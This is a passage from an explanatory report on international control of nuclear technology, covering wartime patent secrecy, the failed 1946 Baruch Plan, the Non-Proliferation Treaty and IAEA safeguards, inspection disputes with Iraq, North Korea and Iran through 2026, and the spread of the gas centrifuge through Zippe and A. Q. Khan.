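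Among inventors without government research contracts, longer secrecy led to less follow-on invention. Relative to comparable patents, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which had been kept secret for longer. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three to four years afterward and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work rather than permanently prevented it. Gross found no effect for government contractors, who could sometimes get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. Citation records begin only in 1947, but he found similar results when he tracked new technical words in patent titles.

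Firms with a high share of secret applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms without government contracts. Some may have stopped inventing, while others may have kept their inventions as trade secrets, and patent data cannot fully separate the two. Secrecy also kept products off the market for a time. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's catalogs for 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were about as common as other new terms.

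Gross tested whether the secrecy held by tracking words that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Before 1945, words from secret patents appeared in non-secret patents and Google's scanned books no more often than other new words did. In 1945 their use jumped in both and stayed higher. This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of print, but it cannot show what foreign spies obtained. The Manhattan Project also kept its work out of print, and spies still obtained its bomb design.

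## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In June 1946, while Congress was writing strict secrecy into American law, the United States proposed to put the world's uranium supplies, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors under an international authority. The Soviet Union proposed to ban atomic weapons before establishing international control. Neither government would accept the other's order, and by the end of the year the talks had effectively failed, though they had not formally ended.

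### From Bohr's appeal to a United Nations commission

In 1944, the year before the first atomic test, Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and begin talks on control before an arms race started. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes his July memorandum to Roosevelt, which called for a complete exchange of information and a guarantee of common security. The memorandum did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing atomic plants. Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr believed he had impressed Roosevelt, but the meeting had mainly made the president wonder whether he was a security risk.

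Two administrators of American wartime science, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had more success. In September 1944 they advised Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. In November 1945 Bush proposed that countries first share basic science, then open their facilities to inspection while gradually exchanging practical knowledge. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

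That month the American, British and Canadian leaders called for a United Nations commission on the subject. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, points out that Soviet diplomats had secured a provision that made the commission answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

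### Why inspection was not enough

To prepare an American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its under secretary. The committee turned to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Robert Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and wrote much of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants began by trying to design a system of inspection, but concluded unanimously that inspection could not work as the only safeguard.

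Much of the work of producing nuclear fuel is the same for power stations and bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. They would need to check every stage from the mine to the weapon. A single gaseous diffusion enrichment plant would require about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to track where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants doubted that able people would take such dreary jobs. They also expected an agency that only inspected to fall behind the science and so miss a factory built on an unfamiliar principle. As long as governments could build these plants, each would fear what the others were doing with theirs and so have a reason to cheat.

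The consultants proposed reserving some atomic work for a new Atomic Development Authority and making it illegal for anyone else. The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that no government knew more about them than it did. Countries and companies could do everything else under license, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, operating small research reactors and eventually running power stations on fuel leased from the Authority.

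Under these rules, an inspector who found a national uranium mine would not have to prove what the ore was for, because the mine itself would be a violation, or a "red light" in the consultants' phrase. In Vaynman and Volpe's later terms, the plan made military and civilian work distinguishable by law because they were not distinguishable by their physics. It relied on the fact that no chain reaction could start without uranium, which seemed to occur in rich deposits in only a few places. A country that cheated would have to hide a series of difficult operations, from mining the ore to building the bomb.

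The Authority could not defend its plants against the country they stood in. It would therefore spread plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could take over those on theirs. The plan offered early warning and a fair start in any new race, but it could not physically stop a determined government.

The plan's weakest technical assumption was *denaturing*, or mixing fuel with another form of the same element to make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process, but thought that turning a power station's fuel into a few weapons might take two or three years. After questions arose in public, General Groves called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to reassess the idea, according to a press release of 9 April (US Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946).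 Zaidi and Dafoe judge that denaturing was always speculative and that history has not borne it out. Without it, many of the power stations that the plan left under national control would have been dangerous too.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. In his speech to the commission on 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also proposed that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself. Baruch argued there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if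 it had prepared in secret. His plan also left private industry a larger role in mining and refining.

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the fight over the veto was pointless. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, explained that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council did. But the veto mattered to the Soviet Union, which had few allies at the United Nations and feared that the Authority would be American in practice. Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

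The order of concessions was a more serious obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would wait until a system of control was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its know-how. But one of the Authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists and reveal its ore deposits before the United States gave up any weapons. Wallace complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their scientific progress and their ore, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

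Zaidi and Dafoe list this early survey among the central elements of Baruch's plan and call it a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn what they wanted and then withdraw. But the original plan, by Barnard and colleagues, had also made control of raw materials the Authority's first task, and Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at any particular time. So a more diplomatic negotiator than Baruch, presenting the original plan, would have faced much the same objection.

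Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order of the American plan on 19 June by putting disarmament before inspection. His treaty would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require all existing ones to be destroyed within three months of its entry into force. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would organize the exchange of scientific information and another would oversee compliance, both subject to the Security Council and its veto. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether a secret Soviet program existed. Historians believe that Moscow did not expect Washington to accept and made the offer mainly for propaganda.

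By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had also lost hope and was negotiating largely so that the Soviet Union would take the blame. In October Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then attacked the plan and Baruch himself before the General Assembly. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko thought the ban on vetoes violated the UN Charter and would probably oppose it in the Security Council.

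The Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. The commission declared a stalemate in May 1948, and talks stopped in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet test. The talks had not slowed either side's program. The American stockpile grew from about seven bombs at the end of 1946 to 50 in 1948.

### What each side knew

Few American officials knew how small that stockpile was. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the true number in 1947.

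American officials also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. Groves usually predicted that the Soviets would need about 20 years to build a bomb. His forecast rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so outsiders had difficulty challenging it. Bush and Conant expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing this freely. A government that expected to keep its monopoly for two decades had little reason to bargain it away. The public was less confident than Groves. In September 1945 surveys, 90% of Americans thought that the country could not keep the secret of the bomb for long, though about 70% opposed sharing it.

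Soviet leaders knew far more than the American offer assumed, because their spies had already obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. Acheson's committee had estimated that the information needed to begin negotiations might save a capable rival up to one year out of five. Washington therefore saw disclosure as a sacrifice, but it was worth less to the Soviets, who already had much of the information. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 also undercut the American promise to share, because it barred any exchange of information on industrial uses with foreign countries until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed. Wu suggests that this may have made other countries doubt American sincerity, although a control treaty would have overridden the act.

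News of Soviet espionage made compromise harder. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, had defected in Ottawa in September 1945 with documents that exposed the British physicist Alan Nunn May. The story of a Soviet spy ring in Canada reached the press in February 1946. British police arrested Nunn May in March, and a court sentenced him in May to ten years in prison. Zaidi and Dafoe report that support for international control fell sharply after the revelations, among officials as well as the public. Scientists who had campaigned for it grew more cautious as rumors spread that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge. Groves may have leaked the spy ring story to strengthen the case for military control of atomic energy, though some historians suspect the FBI.

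Historians disagree about how much the scandal changed American policy toward the Soviet Union. It came within weeks of Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech and a crisis over Soviet troops in Iran, so its effect is hard to isolate. The scandal did not stop Acheson's consultants, who were writing their plan at the time.

### Could a better offer have worked?

The simplest explanation for the failure is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He committed himself fully to building one after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Soviet documents introduced in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not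 have given up his own bomb. But he added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so his testimony also supports those who blame the United States.

Military concerns made the United States reluctant to compromise. The Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and Washington was relying on the bomb to offset Soviet strength in Europe. Baruch and his advisers thought the country would stay ahead for decades, and they preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions. This explains why the Americans did not improve their offer, but it does not show whether the Soviets would have accepted a better one.

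Inspection posed the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that monitoring good enough to reassure one side leaves the other exposed. American planners had great difficulty finding targets in the Soviet Union, and the Authority's surveys could have shown them where the atomic plants were. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about this, since several American generals and journalists favored a preventive war in the late 1940s. Openness was risky for the United States too, because it could have revealed how few bombs the country had. International ownership would have required fewer inspectors, but the Authority would still have needed the right to survey any region.

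Muddled policymaking made an agreement even less likely. Baruch chose advisers who knew little about atomic energy and fought hardest over a veto that hardly mattered. Truman soon regretted appointing him. But Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement, because failure was *overdetermined*, meaning that several causes each made it likely. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of equal strength.

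Oppenheimer thought Washington shared the blame for the plan's failure. According to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, he wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation but not all of it. He faulted American leaders for failing to approach the Soviet leadership directly and for calling for openness while guarding their own secrets. He considered Baruch's plan a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement. Wu likewise criticizes the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

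These critics show that Washington could have made a fairer offer, for example by setting a date for ending bomb production and matching each Soviet disclosure with one of its own. That would have answered Wallace's objection and tested whether Stalin wanted a deal. But Stalin opposed foreign inspectors, so he probably would have refused, and by mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was urging the United States to leave the talks. Still, calling the failure "overdetermined" is a little too strong, because the causes were not independent and each government's refusal to give up the bomb gave the other a reason to refuse.

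### What survived

No government created the Authority. By the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more abundant than the consultants had believed, so owning all the mines was no longer practical. Summerscales traces their emphasis on controlling nuclear material rather than knowledge through all later efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, relies on inspection and leaves mines, enrichment plants and reactors in national hands, an arrangement that the consultants had called hopeless.

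## Civilian nuclear power in exchange for inspection

From 1946 to 1954 the United States refused to share nuclear technology. Acton calls this policy "develop and deny" in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. The policy did not stop the Soviet Union or Britain from building a bomb. Washington then switched to exporting the technology on condition that buyers used it peacefully and allowed inspections. Almost every country has since joined some version of this exchange.

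### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower announced the new policy, known as Atoms for Peace, at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He warned that the knowledge behind atomic weapons would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. He proposed that governments with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in electricity generation, farming and medicine. Unlike the American plan of 1946, his proposal did not require any country to give up its bombs, mines or enrichment plants.

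Congress loosened the law in 1954 so that American companies could export reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. Its statute gave it the job of promoting nuclear energy and checking that countries did not use its help for military purposes. It never became the fuel bank Eisenhower described, because suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analyzed more than 2,000 of these direct agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found that suppliers used them to strengthen their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also used them to support other democracies.

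Early inspections covered only the reactor or fuel that a supplier had sold, so a country could run an uninspected plant next door. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, closed that gap for its members. It sets different duties for two groups of states:

| Members | What they give | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China) | A promise not to help others get nuclear weapons, to share civilian technology, and to negotiate toward disarmament | Fewer nuclear rivals, and no duty to disarm by any date |
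| All other members | A promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material | Access to civilian technology, and assurance that their neighbors are under inspection too |

The treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium or separate plutonium under inspection, so a country can legally come close to having a bomb. It can then withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it.

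### How safeguards work

*Safeguards* are the accounting and inspection that the IAEA uses to check that a country has not diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. They work much like a bank audit:

1. The country declares all its nuclear material, with amounts and locations, and gives the IAEA the design of each plant.
2. Each plant records what enters and leaves, and regularly stops to take stock, usually once a year.
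3. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras watch the places where material could leave.
4. Inspectors compare the records with what they find by counting, weighing and sampling.

The accounting works because, outside a reactor, the amount of each isotope (each form of an element) does not change. Inspectors can therefore calculate the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

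MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result should be zero, but measurements are never exact. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error amounts to 80 kg.

The IAEA judges such gaps against a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb. It sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium is more than 20% uranium-235, compared with 0.7% for natural uranium. Acton reports that some experts think these thresholds are too high because even a beginner could make a bomb with less. In the example above, the measurement error equals ten significant quantities, so inspectors at large plants must take stock more often and rely heavily on seals and cameras.

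Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they sample. If a country has emptied *d* of its *N* containers and inspectors open *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one empty container is about

1 − (1 − n/N)^d

Suppose a store has 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A country that wanted one significant quantity (8 kg) would have to empty eight of them. Inspectors who opened 83 containers would have an even chance of catching it, and opening 250 would raise the chance to 90%. Taking a little from every container would defeat this test, so inspectors also measure some containers very precisely.

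The aim of inspection is *timely detection*, which means noticing that a significant quantity of nuclear material is missing before a country could turn it into a weapon. The IAEA's goal is to detect a loss within about one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used reactor fuel, and a year for uranium at lower enrichment.

Acton explains that safeguards deter cheating through the threat of early exposure, and that people often compare them to burglar alarms. Safeguards cannot physically stop a government that decides to cheat. Like alarms, they protect only the places they cover, as Iraq showed, and do little good if nobody responds, as North Korea showed.

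### India, Iraq and North Korea

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but no inspectors checked. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the explosion did not violate it.

Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters began to agree on common sales rules. In 1976 President Ford suspended American *reprocessing*, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, and President Carter extended the ban indefinitely a year later. A 1978 American law required most buyers to open all their nuclear plants to inspection. But in 2008 the exporters exempted India from their own version of that rule. India can now buy civilian nuclear technology and keep its weapons, which is a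 better deal than the treaty offers countries that agreed not to build them.

Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and passed its inspections. IAEA staff regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel in place, while Iraq secretly worked on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site. The program had grown after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and historians still argue about whether that raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to build one. Inspectors uncovered the program only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere. They also learned that, after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had started a rushed plan to use the inspected fuel in a single bomb, but the war interrupted it.

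Checking declared material was not enough. In 1992 the IAEA's board asked countries to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. The deadline had been 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that now applies in more than 140 states. It requires countries to declare related activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The host may shield unrelated commercial or military secrets, which eases the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

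North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under it until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams, but analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, announced that it was leaving the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

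The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* reports that the bomb used plutonium, so it came from the part of the program that inspectors had questioned 13 years earlier. The inspectors had given ample warning, but other governments could not agree on an effective response. The Security Council later imposed heavy sanctions, but countries can still leave the treaty as easily as before.

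### Iran, from disclosure to bombing

Iran's nuclear program began with American help, which lasted from 1957 to 1979 according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance*. That help included a research reactor in Tehran. Fuhrmann writes in a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations that Iran used fuel pellets irradiated in the reactor for secret plutonium experiments from 1988 to 1992.

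In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water facility at Arak. Inspectors then established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work. When Iran did not comply, the Council imposed sanctions, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

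In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. Inspectors would monitor uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. In return, Iran received relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year, rather than two or three months, to produce enough material for one bomb. Critics objected that the main limits would expire.

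The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to those limits, but President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, ended the extra inspections in February 2021 and started enriching to 60% two months later. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium at that level, which contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

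On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The agency had spent years trying to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the 12-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew were operating, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

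The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November 2025. By then the Security Council had reinstated six resolutions that the 2015 deal had suspended. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged nuclear sites again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

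On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Liechtenstein (2026) notes in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* that the board had not done so for 20 years, but that new sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

As of late November 2026, inspection in Iran had almost stopped. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. It had also been unable to track the highly enriched uranium for about a year and a half, although it usually aims to detect a loss of such material within a month.

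In a statement published by the UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany argue that no technical or safety reason keeps inspectors out. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that he said in November that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim. President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

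Iran's fear of further attacks is reasonable. If inspectors found the missing uranium, Iran's enemies could learn from their reports where to strike. Iraq faced the same trade-off in the 1990s. Separating nuclear plants from a country's other forces does little to ease this trade-off when the plants are targets. Iran is not the first such case, since many of the targeted programs that Fuhrmann covers in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were under IAEA safeguards. But hiding the uranium also preserves Iran's option to build a bomb, and outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more.

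Since the Assad regime fell, Syria's new government has been helping the IAEA resolve questions that had been open for 15 years, according to the UK government's *Syria* (2026).

### The 2026 review conference

The dispute over Iran also contributed to the failure of the treaty's latest review conference, where members try to agree on how well the treaty is working and what to do next. The conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on criticizing Iran, while Iran rejected a sentence saying that it could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected plants. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction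 in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

The five recognized nuclear states cooperated only in removing specific disarmament commitments from the draft, a systematic effort that Flatoff and Kimball describe. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) likewise blames these states' resistance to serious disarmament talks, as well as the war. The treaty's obligations remain in force, and the next conference is due in 2031. But members without nuclear weapons have waited more than half a century for the nuclear states to disarm.

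### Why there are nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared a world in the 1970s with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The gap is encouraging, but it doesn't measure what the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved, because Kennedy was warning of a possibility while he pressed for a ban on nuclear tests.

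Six of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons probably had them before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and India and Pakistan never joined. Only North Korea joined, left and then tested a weapon. South Africa, which no longer has nuclear weapons, built its bombs outside the treaty and dismantled them before joining in 1991. As far as anyone knows, no country has built a bomb from material that IAEA inspectors were monitoring at the time. This is good evidence that safeguards make it hard to use declared material in a bomb, but weaker evidence that they changed what governments wanted, because countries with little interest in a bomb had the least to lose by joining.

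Civilian nuclear aid may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries that received it were more likely to start weapons programs and eventually acquire weapons, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Aid makes a later weapons program cheaper because the program can use the same physicists and reactors. India's test and Iran's plutonium experiments fit this pattern.

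Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's own research emphasizes *sensitive* aid, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design. Montgomery doubts that even this aid helps much. Such transfers happened at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, but many recipients lacked the know-how, industry or management to use them well.

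Causation could also run the other way, since a government that wants the option of a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors. Suppliers favored their enemies' enemies, and those countries may have had more reason than most to want a bomb. Many other countries accepted aid and never tried to build one. Fuhrmann's finding about the odds can still be right, but aid by itself seldom led a country to seek a bomb.

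The bargain also spread civilian technology more widely than it spread the plants that make bomb material. By Acton's count in the mid-2010s, 71 states and Taiwan had significant nuclear activities, but only 15 countries operated enrichment or reprocessing plants.

Alliances explain some of the restraint. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan explored nuclear weapons in the 1970s but stopped under American pressure. Both depended on the United States for their defense and for much of their civilian nuclear technology, so Washington could threaten to withdraw civilian aid.

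Sanctions may also be more effective than their record suggests. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that they work mainly as a threat. Governments that depend on American trade or aid avoid starting a weapons program, so sanctions fall mostly on countries that are hard to dissuade. William Spaniel argues that rivals can also persuade a country not to build a bomb by credibly offering concessions. The 1994 and 2015 agreements both secured some years of restraint.

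Many governments did not want a bomb enough to build one. Montgomery suggests that lack of motivation kept Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from doing more than explore the idea, and stopped Brazil and Argentina only slightly further along. He concedes that motivation is hard to study.

Inspection probably contributed to this restraint, because a government is more willing to forgo a bomb if it can see its neighbors doing the same. The bargain therefore seems to have helped most with undecided countries. It did much less to stop governments that had decided to build a bomb, although the 1994 freeze suggests that inspectors could help delay even such a government.

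## The gas centrifuge: a commercial secret that spread

Inspectors can check only the plants they know about, and the gas centrifuge made it much easier to hide one. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, and a centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move outward. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Scott Kemp of MIT, who writes that a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

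Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Kemp explain in Physics Today (2008) that banning the centrifuge is hardly an option, because it is the cheapest way to make fuel for nuclear power stations. But a plant big enough to fuel one large reactor could instead make material for dozens of bombs a year. The switch might take only days, so other governments may not have time to react even if the plant is under inspection.

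### How the design came west

Manhattan Project engineers tried centrifuges but abandoned them, partly because the trial machines kept breaking down. Soviet institutes solved the problem after the war with the help of captured scientists, including an Austrian named Gernot Zippe. The physicist Manfred von Ardenne got Zippe out of a detention camp in 1946 to work at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Zippe helped build a small, reliable centrifuge under the German physicist Max Steenbeck.

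The Soviet Union let Zippe leave in 1956, and he took his knowledge of the technology with him. According to Jack Boureston's history in Nuclear Engineering International, he realized at a conference the following year how advanced his Soviet team's designs were, and patented the technology. From 1958 to 1960 he repeated the work at the University of Virginia. Both the project and his final report were unclassified.

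American officials had worried about centrifuges for some time. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) recounts that in 1954 the authorities in occupied West Germany, at Washington's urging, stopped a German firm from selling three centrifuges to Brazil. Brazil got them a few years later, when West Germany could decide for itself. In December 1959 the US Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification warned in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* (Marshall, 1959) that an open design could give an "unfriendly nation" an important part of a weapons program.

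Two months later the commission told other agencies that 20 countries could build a plant making enough material for about ten bombs a year. Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge, estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years, Brazil or Israel six and a half, and Egypt or Cuba eight, with outside help.

Christian Herter, the secretary of state, and John McCone, the commission's chairman, set out to persuade West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their latest work, as Britain already had. This was awkward for the West Germans because they had accepted a ban on nuclear weapons in 1954, and secret nuclear research would look like a way around it. German companies might also think that Washington was protecting its monopoly on reactor fuel. German law prevented the government from classifying research that the British or Dutch left open, so the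 three governments had to act together.

When an American team visited in July 1960, German officials agreed more readily than it had expected, but they wanted the talks kept quiet. Within weeks, the trade publication *Nucleonics Week* reported them. The story reached the front pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* on 11 October, and two days later the West German government confirmed that it was classifying its centrifuge work. The Dutch, who Kleemans notes had themselves asked Washington for nuclear secrets in 1946, followed early in 1961. The informal, unwritten arrangement later became known as the "gentlemen's agreement".

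The secret was incomplete from the start, because the agreement covered only new developments and German scientists had already published a good deal. The Soviet Union had the technology, and Steenbeck now lived in East Germany. British officials thought that a country could produce bomb material, though not economically, from published information. McCone admitted to Congress that keeping the secret might be "an almost entirely impossible thing", but he thought it was worth trying. The press coverage also alerted readers around the world to a cheap route to the bomb, much as the silence in physics journals had alerted Flerov in 1942.

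The four governments could still protect the practical know-how behind better machines. In the United States, no more than about 600 people had clearance for it by the end of 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion (the method used at Oak Ridge), but the serious leak came from the Netherlands.

### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

European governments worried that the American near-monopoly on enriched uranium could leave their power stations without fuel. In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together, and the next year their industrial partners founded Urenco to sell enrichment services. Urenco was a commercial success, and centrifuges eventually replaced gaseous diffusion around the world.

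Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm under contract to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he gained access to classified designs. A veteran of the program blamed this on the Dutch partner being "in a hurry" to set up a German machine. India's nuclear test that May prompted Khan to help Pakistan, which had decided on a weapons program about two years earlier. He copied blueprints and left for Pakistan in 1975.

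Pakistan needed parts and machinery to make use of the blueprints. It sent purchasing agents to its embassies, and Khan used his contacts in Europe to buy equipment that also had ordinary industrial uses. The resulting plant produced the material for Pakistan's first bomb.

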